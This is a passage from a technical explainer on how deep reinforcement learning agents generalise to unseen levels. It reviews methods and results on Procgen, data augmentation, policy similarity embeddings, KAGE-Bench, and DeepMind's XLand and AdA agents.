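| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 6.4 / 5.6 |
| Ninja | 7.3 / 5.9 | 8.9 / 6.6 | 8.9 / 6.8 |

Climber is the best evidence for Raileanu and Fergus's argument. PPG and IDAAC score the same on the training levels, but IDAAC scores three times as much on new ones. BigFish shows a similar pattern. In Plunder, IDAAC already has most of its lead on the training levels, so it mainly improves how well the agent learns the game. In Maze, IDAAC has a much smaller gap between training and new levels than PPO, but only because it does worse on the training levels. In Ninja, the game in the example, IDAAC is barely ahead of PPG.

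BigFish and Plunder also have a large effect on the average, because PPO does so badly in them. When each game's return on new levels is divided by PPO's, IDAAC averages about 1.34 and PPG about 1.31 over the other 14 games. IDAAC is still ahead in 11 of the 16 games, though often narrowly.

To test DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus changed one part at a time. One variant kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. Another predicted both values and advantages from a single network. DAAC beat both variants on new levels in most games, which supports predicting advantages. But it also beat them on the training levels in most games, so some of the difference comes from better training. The adversarial loss raised the average on Procgen only from 162.3 to 163.7, with a standard deviation of about 6 across runs.

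DAAC and IDAAC did better than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC on three simulated control tasks with background videos that they hadn't seen in training. Raileanu and Fergus expect hiding the order of observations to help most when the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach, and plays levels of different lengths.

### Features left over from early training

Generalisation also suffers because an agent's training data change as it learns. At first the agent dies early and sees only the openings of levels, and later it sees the rest. The true values change too as the policy improves, and so do the bootstrapped targets.

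Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such changes do lasting harm. They used image classification, where they could control the data exactly. They trained a network for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the training data in one of three ways and gradually undid the change. The last 1,500 passes used the full set with correct labels.

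| Training data in the early passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn at every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small subset that grows | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks eventually fit the training data almost perfectly, so the training error did not reveal the problem. Training on the growing subset, which most resembles how an agent gradually reaches new parts of its levels, raised the test error by more than half.

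Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps old features that are good enough for the new data instead of learning better ones. They call these legacy features. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on the correct data, and measured how useful the features from the first stage were. Features that allowed about 60% accuracy on the correct data markedly reduced final test accuracy. Features that allowed only about 30% did little harm, presumably because the network replaced them. This result also counts against the idea that the early training had simply made the networks less able to learn.

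Their remedy for agents, iterated relearning (ITER), repeats policy distillation during training. Each time, a new student network learns to copy the current agent's action probabilities and values while the agent keeps training, and then the student replaces the agent. The student learns from a policy that is already fairly good, so its training data shift less than the agent's did.

On six Procgen games with 500 training levels each, ITER raised PPO's average return on new levels. In Climber, the return on training levels didn't rise, which is evidence of better generalisation. In BigFish, both returns rose. Igl and colleagues chose games in which PPO beat random play and had a clear gap between its returns on training and new levels, so the result may not hold for the rest of the suite. They also acknowledge that copying a network can improve its test accuracy even when the data never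 shifted, so ITER's success doesn't prove that shifting data caused the problem.

### Errors that bootstrapping corrects last

Even when the policy stays the same, bootstrapping makes the network slower to correct errors that successive states share than errors that alternate between them. Suppose the network overestimates the value of every state by 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target includes the next state's discounted value, so it is too high by 0.99. The estimate is then only 0.01 above the target, and the network corrects it slowly. If the estimates are instead too high by 1 in one state, too low by 1 in the next, and so on, the target is too low wherever the estimate is too high, and the gap between them is 1.99.

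Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for a table of values. They split the error into patterns over the states, which are the eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities. After training for a time t, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has shrunk by the factor

$$e^{-t(1 - \gamma\lambda)}$$

A constant error has λ = 1, and an error that alternates from step to step has λ = −1. When γ = 0.99, the alternating error shrinks 199 times as fast as the constant one. An agent that learns from complete returns, without bootstrapping, corrects all error patterns at the same rate.

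An agent that bootstraps therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states before it learns the overall shape of the value function. This may harm generalisation because what a network learns about one state transfers only to states it represents similarly. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function. The networks fitted the training states but predicted poorly between them, much as the legacy-feature explanation suggests.

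They also measured how much an update for one state changed a network's predictions for others. In games with frequent rewards, this effect was weaker in networks trained by bootstrapping than in untrained networks or those trained with policy gradients, so the bootstrapped networks' updates resembled those of a lookup table. Distilling the finished policy, a step that involves no bootstrapping, improved play on new Procgen levels. The theorem covers only a table and a fixed policy, so the argument for deep networks rests on these experiments.

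### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to fit new data. A network that has lost plasticity does badly even on its training data, whereas one with legacy features fits new training data well and fails only on the test. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found plasticity loss in agents that, like PPO, learn only from their current policy's play. According to Keshari's summary of their work, it appears when the data shift, including on Procgen.

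Restoring plasticity should help an agent learn its training levels, and its return on new levels may rise simply because it has learned the game better. A higher test return is therefore not enough to show that restoring plasticity reduces memorisation.

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote that many measurements correlate with loss of plasticity but that nobody had clearly identified what causes it. They studied how the amount of randomness in actions affects plasticity in PPO agents that control continuous movements. They tested the agents on plasticity benchmarks and a real robot arm with seven joints, not on held-out game levels.

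### Controlled bootstrapping

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes how Q-learning can inflate its own estimates. Suppose a jump earns a reward. The next frame looks almost the same, so raising the estimate for "jump" in the first frame also raises it in the second. The target for the first frame includes the highest estimate in the second, which is now likely to be the one for "jump", so the first frame's estimate rises further. If the agent kept replaying one such step with reward r and discount factor γ, the estimate would approach r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.

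The method has several safeguards:

- It trains several Q-networks, 16 in the Atari experiments. One network chooses the action for a target and another scores it.
- After a rewarded step, the target can't use the action that the agent has just taken.
- A cap based on returns along the agent's greedy play limits how large a target can be.
- If the largest weight in a layer is far above that layer's 99th percentile, the algorithm resets the whole layer to restore plasticity. The limit on Atari was six times.

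On new Procgen levels, the method's ordinary mean score is 0.40 and PPO's is 0.33, a smaller lead than by the interquartile mean given earlier. The PPO figure comes from the published Procgen results, not from a new run. The biggest improvements were in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot. The main results don't include returns on the training levels, so they can't show whether the agent generalises better or has just learned the games better.

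The tests of individual safeguards used four Atari games, with each agent trained and tested on the same game. The ban on repeating a rewarded action and the resets each clearly helped only in Alien, while larger ensembles helped more consistently. Ensembles can improve generalisation on their own, as the previous section described, so the Procgen result may be due more to the number of networks than to controlled bootstrapping.

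### Hyperbolic networks

HYPER++, the agent from Klein and colleagues, uses hyperbolic geometry instead of ordinary flat geometry in the network's last layers. Each state in a game can lead to several others, so the possible futures form a tree whose number of branches grows exponentially with depth. The space within a given distance of a point also grows exponentially with that distance in hyperbolic geometry, but much more slowly in flat geometry, so a tree fits in hyperbolic space with less distortion.

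Earlier hyperbolic agents were unstable. They placed features inside a ball, where distances are stretched by the factor

$$\frac{2}{1 - \lVert x \rVert^2}$$

for a ball of radius 1. This factor is 4.7 at a distance of 0.76 from the centre and about 1,000 at 0.999. Features tend to grow during training, and near the edge the updates can become enormous. Klein and colleagues limit the size of the features and switch to the hyperboloid, a different set of coordinates for the same space that avoids this factor. They also have the value function predict probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number, which makes learning steadier when the targets move.

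Much of the improvement doesn't depend on hyperbolic geometry. On new levels, ordinary PPO had an interquartile mean of 0.26, a flat network with the same stabilising measures as HYPER++ reached 0.35, and HYPER++ itself reached 0.40. HYPER++ reached only 0.34 when it used the ball instead of the hyperboloid. The ball and the hyperboloid describe the same space, so the difference must come from how easily the network trains.

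With PPO, HYPER++ improved on both training and new levels, so better training explains part of its success. The earlier results with PPG are stronger evidence of better generalisation, because HYPER++ hardly changed the score on training levels but raised it by 0.05 on new ones. Klein and colleagues studied how hyperbolic agents learn, but did not establish what structure the agents' features capture or which games suit these agents.

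## Which representations carry over to new levels?

Some features of an image, such as the distance to the next pit, determine the right action on every level. Others, such as the background colour, only happen to correlate with the right action on the training levels. An agent can score well in training by using either kind, but only the first kind carries over to new levels.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call reliance on the second kind observational overfitting. When they mapped which pixels most affected an agent's choices in Sonic the Hedgehog, the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures stood out. All of these change as Sonic moves through a level, so they indicate how far he has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

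Song and colleagues then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40.

### The same game with different pictures

To study the problem in isolation, Song and colleagues built levels that differ only in what the agent sees. The observation on level θ is

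$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here s is the underlying state, f produces features that mean the same thing on every level, g produces features whose meaning changes from level to level, and h joins the two. The dynamics and rewards are the same on every level.

An agent can learn to rely on a feature that is only useful on its training levels. For example, suppose the state is a single number s and the right action is −s. On the only training level, the features f and g both equal s, and the policy is a weighted sum of the two. Any weights that add up to −1 produce the right action. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally and stops at −0.5 each. On a new level where f still equals s but g equals −s, the two terms cancel and the action is always 0. If the agent had trained on both levels, the only weights that fit would have been −1 for f and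 0 for g.

Song and colleagues ran a larger version of this with 100 features from f and 1,000 from g. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of g features. They also proved that gradient descent can't remove the harmful part of the solution in a one-step version of the problem.

In another version, half of each image came from f and half from g. In a test of memorisation, the agent saw only the g half, which contains nothing that carries over to new levels. A small network designed for Atari could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA network couldn't memorise even two. The largest network had 823,000 parameters and the smallest 600,000, so more parameters did not make a network memorise more. The larger networks also generalised better, both in this artificial task and in CoinRun.

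### Data augmentation

Data augmentation crops, recolours or otherwise alters the training images so that the agent can't depend on the details that change. To use it, the researcher has to know of an alteration that doesn't change the right action.

The simplest approach is to feed altered images straight into PPO, but this distorts PPO's objective. Suppose an agent jumps with a probability of 0.8 when it sees the original image and 0.2 when it sees a recoloured copy. PPO's ratio of new to old probability should be 1 before the policy has changed, but if the old probability is computed from the original and the new one from the copy, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

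Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, leave PPO's objective as it is and add two penalties. Their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), compares each image s with an altered copy f(s):

$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2$$

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

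The first penalty measures how much the action probabilities change, and the second measures how much the value estimate changes. With only two possible actions, the policy in the example above has a G_π of 0.83. The penalties adjust only the network's outputs for the altered copy, pulling them towards its outputs for the original.

The best alteration differs between games, with no obvious pattern. Cropping was best in about half of the Procgen games, and random changes of colour were best in Ninja, Climber and Miner. In CoinRun and Jumper, the best was random convolution, which passes the image through a filter with random weights, changing colours and textures but mostly preserving shapes. Raileanu and colleagues therefore developed UCB-DrAC, which chooses among eight alterations during training. It favours those that have recently led to high training returns, with a bonus for those it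 has rarely tried.

The table gives average scores over the 16 games, scaled so that PPO scores 100 on each set of levels. RAD is the simple approach without the penalties.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, always cropping | 113 | 133 |
| DrAC, alteration chosen at random | 100 | 103 |
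| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |

Raileanu and colleagues picked the "best" alterations by their scores on new levels, which favours the first two rows. UCB-DrAC did just as well without this advantage. When the alteration suited the game, the penalties made little difference relative to the standard deviations, which are around 10 points. They made a large difference with unsuitable alterations, such as greyscale images or random convolution in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, where RAD did far worse than PPO and DrAC did about as well as PPO or better.

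These agents still depended heavily on the background. Raileanu and colleagues took a frame from one playthrough and found the frame with the most similar features in a playthrough with another background. They then searched the first playthrough for the closest match to that second frame. This match was within one step of the original frame 20.5% of the time for PPO and 27.7% for UCB-DrAC.

An unsuitable alteration can also teach the agent the wrong action. In the platform game, the coin is on the right, so the agent should move right. Flipping the image puts the coin on the left, so the agent should now move left, but DrAC's penalty would push it to act the same way in both images. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that cropping speeds up learning on many benchmarks, but that how much altering images helps generalisation depends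 heavily on which alteration the researcher chooses.

Colour can matter in the same way. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) trained agents to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Random convolution had worked well when all the obstacles were the same colour. In the new task it hurt generalisation, because it made red and green hard to tell apart.

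### Behavioural similarity

Agarwal and colleagues' own method decides which images should look alike to the network by comparing what the agent should do in them. An older way to compare states is the bisimulation distance, which compares future rewards. If each action has only one possible result, the distance between states x and y under a given policy is

$$d(x,y) = |r_x - r_y| + \gamma\, d(x', y')$$

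where r is the reward at the current step and x′ and y′ are the next states. When the results are random, the last term becomes the smallest average distance that any pairing of possible next states can achieve.

Suppose two levels each take four steps to finish, with 10 points for the last step and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent has to jump at step 2 on level A and at step 3 on level B, and moves right at every other step. Call the states a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄. The agent should jump in both a₂ and b₃. Their current rewards are both 0, the next pair's rewards differ by 10, and so do those of the pair after that, because level B has already ended. The distance is therefore

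$$d(a_2, b_3) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 10 = 17.1$$

By contrast, a₂ and b₂ have the same future rewards, so their distance is 0, although the agent must jump in one and keep running in the other. A network that learned these distances would group states that need different actions.

The policy similarity metric replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the best actions in two states. In this example, that difference is 0 if the best actions match and 1 if they don't, and "right" counts as the best action once a level is finished.

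| Pair of states | Best actions | Bisimulation distance | Policy similarity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ and b₂ | Jump, right | 0 | 1.9 |
| a₂ and b₃ | Jump, jump | 17.1 | 0 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that supports the new metric. If an agent in a new level copies the best action from the most similar state in a familiar level, its total discounted disagreement with the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between the two starting states. If that distance is 0, the copied policy is optimal. An agent can't use this rule directly, because measuring the distance requires the best policy for the new level.

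Policy similarity embeddings instead build the metric into the network's features:

1. Find good policies for the training levels and calculate the distances between states on different levels.
2. Convert each distance d into a similarity Γ = exp(−d/β), which is 1 for identical behaviour and close to 0 for very different behaviour.
3. For each state y on one level, find the most similar state x̃ on another level.
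4. Train the network to give x̃ and y similar features, and to give y different features from the other states, while it also learns to act.

The loss for the last step is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)} + \sum_{x' \neq \tilde{x}} \big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

where s measures how similar the network's features are for two states and λ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The factor 1 − Γ stops the loss from separating states that call for the same behaviour.

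Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a game in which a block has to jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. The game has 286 combinations of obstacle position and floor height, and they used 18 for training. The table gives the percentage of the other 268 that the agents solved. Interpolation means the training levels were spread over the possible positions and heights, and extrapolation means they were clustered together.

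| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout and a penalty on large weights | 17.8 | 10.2 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 |
| Random convolution with bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 |
| Random convolution with policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 |

Augmentation and policy similarity worked much better together than separately. Bisimulation made augmentation less effective, as the example with the two levels suggests. Extrapolation remained hard, and even the best agents mainly solved levels close to the training ones.

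The agents in this test learned by copying the best actions. On the Distracting Control Suite, Agarwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead and estimated the distances from policies that the agent had learned. They trained with two background videos and tested with 30 others. Adding policy similarity to DrQ, an augmentation method for Q-learning, raised the score on the walking task from 709 to 829. Both agents started from the same pretrained policies.

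The method assumes that the agent can play the training levels reasonably well and that similar sequences of actions recur across levels. In the jumping game, it still worked when the policies used to compute the distances took the wrong action 40% of the time, but not when those policies were completely random.

### Contrastive and predictive losses

Other methods give the network an extra task that requires neither rewards nor good policies. A contrastive loss trains it to recognise two altered copies of the same image among other images. With s again measuring similarity, the loss for copies x and y is

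$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\lambda s(x,y)}}{e^{\lambda s(x,y)} + \sum_{x'} e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

Suppose λ is 5 and the copies have a similarity of 0.9. If the only other image has a similarity of 0.1 to y, the loss is 0.02. If that similarity is also 0.9, the network doesn't distinguish the copy from the other image, and the loss is 0.69.

CURL applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Predictive losses instead train the features at one moment to contain information about later moments or the results of the agent's actions. Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier methods of both kinds compare observations within one environment, whereas theirs compares states in different environments.

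These losses are based on the assumption that whatever helps to recognise or predict images also helps the agent to act. This is often true, because the positions of monsters and walls are useful for both. But the clouds in Sonic don't help the agent to act, even though they distinguish one moment from another and move predictably as Sonic runs. Neither kind of loss trains the network to ignore the clouds unless the alterations hide them.

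### Removing information

Some methods reduce overfitting by removing information, since a network can't overfit to information it doesn't receive. An information bottleneck adds noise to the features and penalises the network for how much information about the image gets through, so the network has to keep the information that earns the most reward. Other methods learn a mask that covers unimportant pixels. IDAAC's adversarial loss removes information about how far the agent has got through a level. These methods all assume that the right action depends on only part of the image and that the network will learn which part.

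IBAC-SNI combines a bottleneck with selectively added noise. When Raileanu and colleagues tested it on Procgen, it scored 103 on new levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. It did better than the other methods in maze-like games, including Heist and Miner, but worse than UCB-DrAC across the suite. Their version also used augmentation and a penalty on large weights, so the improvement over PPO may not come from the bottleneck alone.

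Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that, in many such methods, the network that decides what to remove has learned only from the training levels. On a new level, it may therefore hide a monster and leave the background visible.

Their solution uses an attention network, which divides the image's features into a grid and lets each position gather information from the others. For every pair of positions, a learned switch decides whether information can pass between them. In the first layer, the switch depends only on those two positions, so an unfamiliar background elsewhere can't affect it. An extra loss pushes the network to use a fraction α of all possible paths from input to output:

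$$L_{\text{mask}} = \left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{possible paths}}\right)^2$$

They set α to 0.05 and compared this design with three others on ten Procgen games, using 200 training levels. The others included an ordinary attention network and a design that added a learned mask over the pixels. Each cell gives the return on training levels, followed by the return on new ones.

| Game | Convolutional network | Attention | Attention with pixel mask | Sparse attention |
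|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.7 / 2.4 | 14.4 / 11.3 | 15.8 / 12.0 | 26.5 / 21.6 |
| Dodgeball | 6.9 / 2.2 | 5.3 / 3.9 | 6.8 / 4.9 | 13.2 / 11.0 |
| Chaser | 7.8 / 6.1 | 3.2 / 2.7 | 2.3 / 2.3 | 9.3 / 8.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.8 / 8.9 | 9.7 / 8.4 | 9.3 / 8.2 | 9.5 / 8.8 |
| Heist | 7.4 / 2.0 | 6.5 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 2.7 | 8.4 / 4.1 |
| Maze | 9.3 / 4.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 4.5 | 9.8 / 5.4 |

The pixel mask raised the attention network's return on new levels in four of the ten games and lowered it in six, mostly by small amounts. This supports the claim that such masks are unreliable. Horsch and colleagues extend the argument to bottlenecks and other learned representations, but pixel masks are the only alternative they tested.

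Sparse attention did better than ordinary attention on new levels in all ten games, but it also did much better on the training levels in BigFish, Dodgeball and Chaser. In Dodgeball, the gap between training and new levels is larger with sparse attention, at 2.3 against 1.5 with ordinary attention. Much of its advantage therefore comes from learning the games better, and the returns alone don't show how much comes from a more reliable mask.

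### Network design and regularisation

Changing the network requires less knowledge of the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels using several standard techniques from supervised learning. An L2 penalty keeps the network's weights small, and dropout switches off random units during training. They also augmented the images by covering random rectangles with random colours. All three techniques reduced the gap between training and test performance, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining several techniques helped only slightly more, so they probably address much the same problem.

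Larger networks help too, though size alone doesn't reliably predict how well a network will do on new levels. On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of the IMPALA network, and the wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels. Song and colleagues likewise found that larger networks needn't memorise more. But when they trained well-known image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels, networks with 50 and 152 layers both scored 5.5 out of 10 on new levels. The best, Inception-ResNet-v2, scored 6.5, and AlexNet scored 3.0 despite a perfect score in training.

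Trumpp and colleagues' Impoola changes one step in the IMPALA network. The standard network turns a Procgen image into 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells and passes all 2,048 numbers to the next layer, which learns a separate weight for every position. Impoola first averages each map, so the next layer receives only 32 numbers. A monster then contributes about the same amount to these averages wherever it appears. Trumpp and colleagues saw the largest improvements in games whose view doesn't stay centred on the character, where objects appear in more varied positions.

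Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise complicated behaviour instead of large weights. They blend one input gradually into another and record how the network's output changes along the way. They then fit a sum of standard curves T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which higher numbers mean more bends, and calculate the effective degree from the coefficients c:

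$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|$$

An output of 0.5 + 0.3T₁ follows a straight line and has an effective degree of 0.3. Adding a slight wiggle of 0.2T₅ raises the effective degree to 1.3. The training loss includes the average effective degree over many such blends, so the network learns to avoid wiggles that don't reduce the rest of the loss enough to offset this penalty.

Zhang and colleagues added this penalty to PPO's policy network and trained on 500 hard levels of four Procgen games, with three runs each. The agents reached higher final returns on unseen levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. The method assumes that the simpler solution is the one that generalises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the easiest features to use are the wrong ones. This could happen with Sonic's scoreboard, because a timer in a fixed corner is easier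 to read than a moving landscape.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

*KAGE-Bench* uses a platform game in which the physics and rewards stay fixed and only the appearance changes, whereas a new level in Procgen changes the layout and appearance together. Each of the 34 tests in *KAGE-Bench* changes one setting between training and evaluation. The standard agent is PPO with a convolutional network, trained ten times per test for 25 million steps.

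The agent succeeds if it travels at least 490 units in 500 steps. The table shows averages for each kind of change.

| What changes | Number of tests | Loss of distance | Success before | Success after | Relative drop in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 21% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 81% |
| Colour of the ground and obstacles | 1 | 4% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% |
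| Background | 10 | 31% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% |
| Appearance of the character | 5 | 2% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% |

Filters and lighting reduced success the most on average, but results varied widely within each group. Going from a black background to random noise cut success by 99%, while going from three background pictures to a fourth had no effect. Adding characters at fixed places in the level had almost no effect, even when they looked like the agent. Characters that followed the camera, and so stayed in view, cut success by 14% to 31%, and seven moving shapes identical to the agent cut it by 92%. The order in the table therefore depends on the researchers' choice of tests, which they made after trying many settings on the same kind of PPO agent.

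In many tests, the agent kept moving but failed the task. A perfect run covers about 500 units, and an agent that falls more than about ten units short has failed. When the ground changed from cyan to red, the average distance fell only from 452 to 434, but the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.32. Moving right is nearly always correct, and the agent can do it without interpreting the picture. But it needs the picture to time its jumps, and a few badly timed jumps lose enough distance to make the run a failure.

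A policy that ignores the image and always moves right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time. But each jump loses 10 points, so its return is about −5,000, while trained agents average between about −100 and −300 on the images they trained on. Success and return should therefore be reported together. The benchmark also uses each agent's best result from any point in training, even on the changed images, so agents would usually do somewhat worse at the end of training than the table shows.

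The researchers also tried augmentation with randomly coloured rectangles on eight of the hardest tests, and it helped in seven. With seven lookalike shapes, success rose from 0.06 without augmentation to 0.34 with it, and with four added lights it rose from 0.04 to 0.23. With a large change of hue, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. In the eighth test, where the ground changed colour, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

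Agents trained with random cropping and resizing failed to learn even the training version, as did those using CURL, DrQ or another augmentation method called SVEA. The researchers attribute this to changes in the positions of objects on the screen, which the agent needs to time its jumps. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also use a different kind of learning algorithm from PPO, which may have contributed to their failure. In Procgen, by contrast, cropping was the most useful alteration.

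### What better features can and can't repair

When only the picture changes, good enough features could in principle close the gap completely. *KAGE-Bench* includes a short proof of why. If O(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o, the agent's behaviour in that state is

$$\pi_O(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O(o \mid s)$$

A new appearance changes only O. If the network computes the same features for both versions of every state, its behaviour and return stay the same. The remaining failures on these tests are therefore failures of representation, so training a better image encoder or using a frozen pretrained one is a reasonable response.

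Features can't supply information that the image doesn't contain, so no way of processing the image would reveal the route in the maze with hidden walls. Even when the walls are visible, the agent must not only recognise them but also find its way through a layout it has never seen. With Horsch and colleagues' sparse attention, an agent solved 98% of its training mazes but only 54% of new ones.

Comparing sparse attention with ExpGen, which explores when its policies disagree, helps to separate the problem of representation from that of exploration. Sparse attention helped far more than exploration in BigFish, but less in Maze. It raised the return on new levels from 2.4 to 21.6 in BigFish, but only from 4.7 to 5.4 in Maze. Adding exploration to PPO raised the return by about 3 points in both games, from 2.9 to 6.0 in BigFish and from 5.6 to 8.3 in Maze.

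## How much does variety in training help, and does the choice of levels matter?

Agents that train on millions of different tasks can often complete new ones at the first attempt, but the choice of levels also matters. Many of the levels that a random generator produces are trivial or impossible, and an agent learns little from either. On one four-legged robot, making the random training levels easier raised success on new levels from 35% to 62%. The best automatic method for choosing levels reached 64%.

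In Procgen, training on more levels of a game narrows the gap between an agent's performance on those levels and on new levels of the same game. The largest experiments also vary the goal, the rules and the other players.

### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained agents in XLand, a space of 3D games. Each task consists of a world, a goal for every player, and the other players' policies. The worlds have ramps, raised floors and movable objects in three colours. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding the purple sphere while standing near a yellow cube. If a goal can consist of three alternative sets of three conditions, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

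The agent sees a first-person colour image and a description of its own goal. In each 900-step episode, it earns a point for every step at which the goal is satisfied, but it isn't shown the points. Its learning algorithm, V-MPO, is model-free, like PPO.

Stooke and colleagues didn't train on every task the generator produced. For each candidate, they had the agent and a random policy play ten episodes each, and they kept the task only if it met three conditions:

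- the agent rarely achieved a high score on it;
- the agent usually did better than the random policy;
- the random policy did badly.

The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained side by side with different thresholds, and altered copies of the stronger agents periodically replaced the weaker ones. Training ran for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent had played about 700,000 games.

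The main test used 11,746 generated tasks that the agent had never seen. A few are impossible even for people, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. The agent earned some reward in all the others, though a single point out of 900 was enough to count. Its median score was 112%, where 100% is the best that a mixture of earlier agents achieved rather than perfect play.

Another 42 tasks were handmade, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on them, which is at least 65% of the best possible score. Some of these tasks could never have come up in training. In one, the agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues describe this as tool use, but also suggest that the agent may just throw things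 about when it has no better option.

In a simplified version of the system, training without the task filter cut the score on the agent's weaker games (the 10th percentile) by about 65%. XLand had just as much variety without the filter, but the agent spent much of its time on tasks from which it learned nothing.

### AdA's memory

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it in a version of XLand with extra rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The agent often can't see all of a rule, so it has to experiment.

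Each training episode has one to six attempts, called trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world returns to its starting state after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. This memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. At each step, it receives the current image and stored features from earlier steps, which carry information about past actions and rewards.

Suppose that in the first trial the agent brings two objects together and both disappear, leaving it with nothing. In the second trial, the network's inputs still include features from that mistake, so it can choose a different pair without any change to its weights. Training encourages this use of memory because an agent that remembers what it has tried gets more reward in later trials. The agent is guessing by elimination, as in the clothing game, but on a far larger scale.

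The main single-player version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Extra trials raised its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 handmade tasks, its median score improved over successive trials about as quickly as that of human players, who reported a lag in the controls that may have held them back. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even with a pool this large, the agent had little practice with them.

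Of AdA's scores, only the one from the first trial is comparable with the zero-shot scores of agents that get one attempt. It matched the score of an agent trained with a single trial per episode, so learning to adapt did not lower AdA's performance on the first attempt.

The AdA team also varied the number of tasks in the training pool while keeping the network the same size. Agents trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on new tasks than agents trained with a pool of 200 million. The difference was greatest on the tasks the agents found hardest, and it was larger for the bigger of the two networks tested. This is unusually direct evidence that variety helps, although each comparison relied on a single training run.

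Here too, agents did much better on new tasks when their training tasks were chosen by a filter like XLand's or by a form of prioritised level replay (explained below) than when those tasks were drawn uniformly from the pool.

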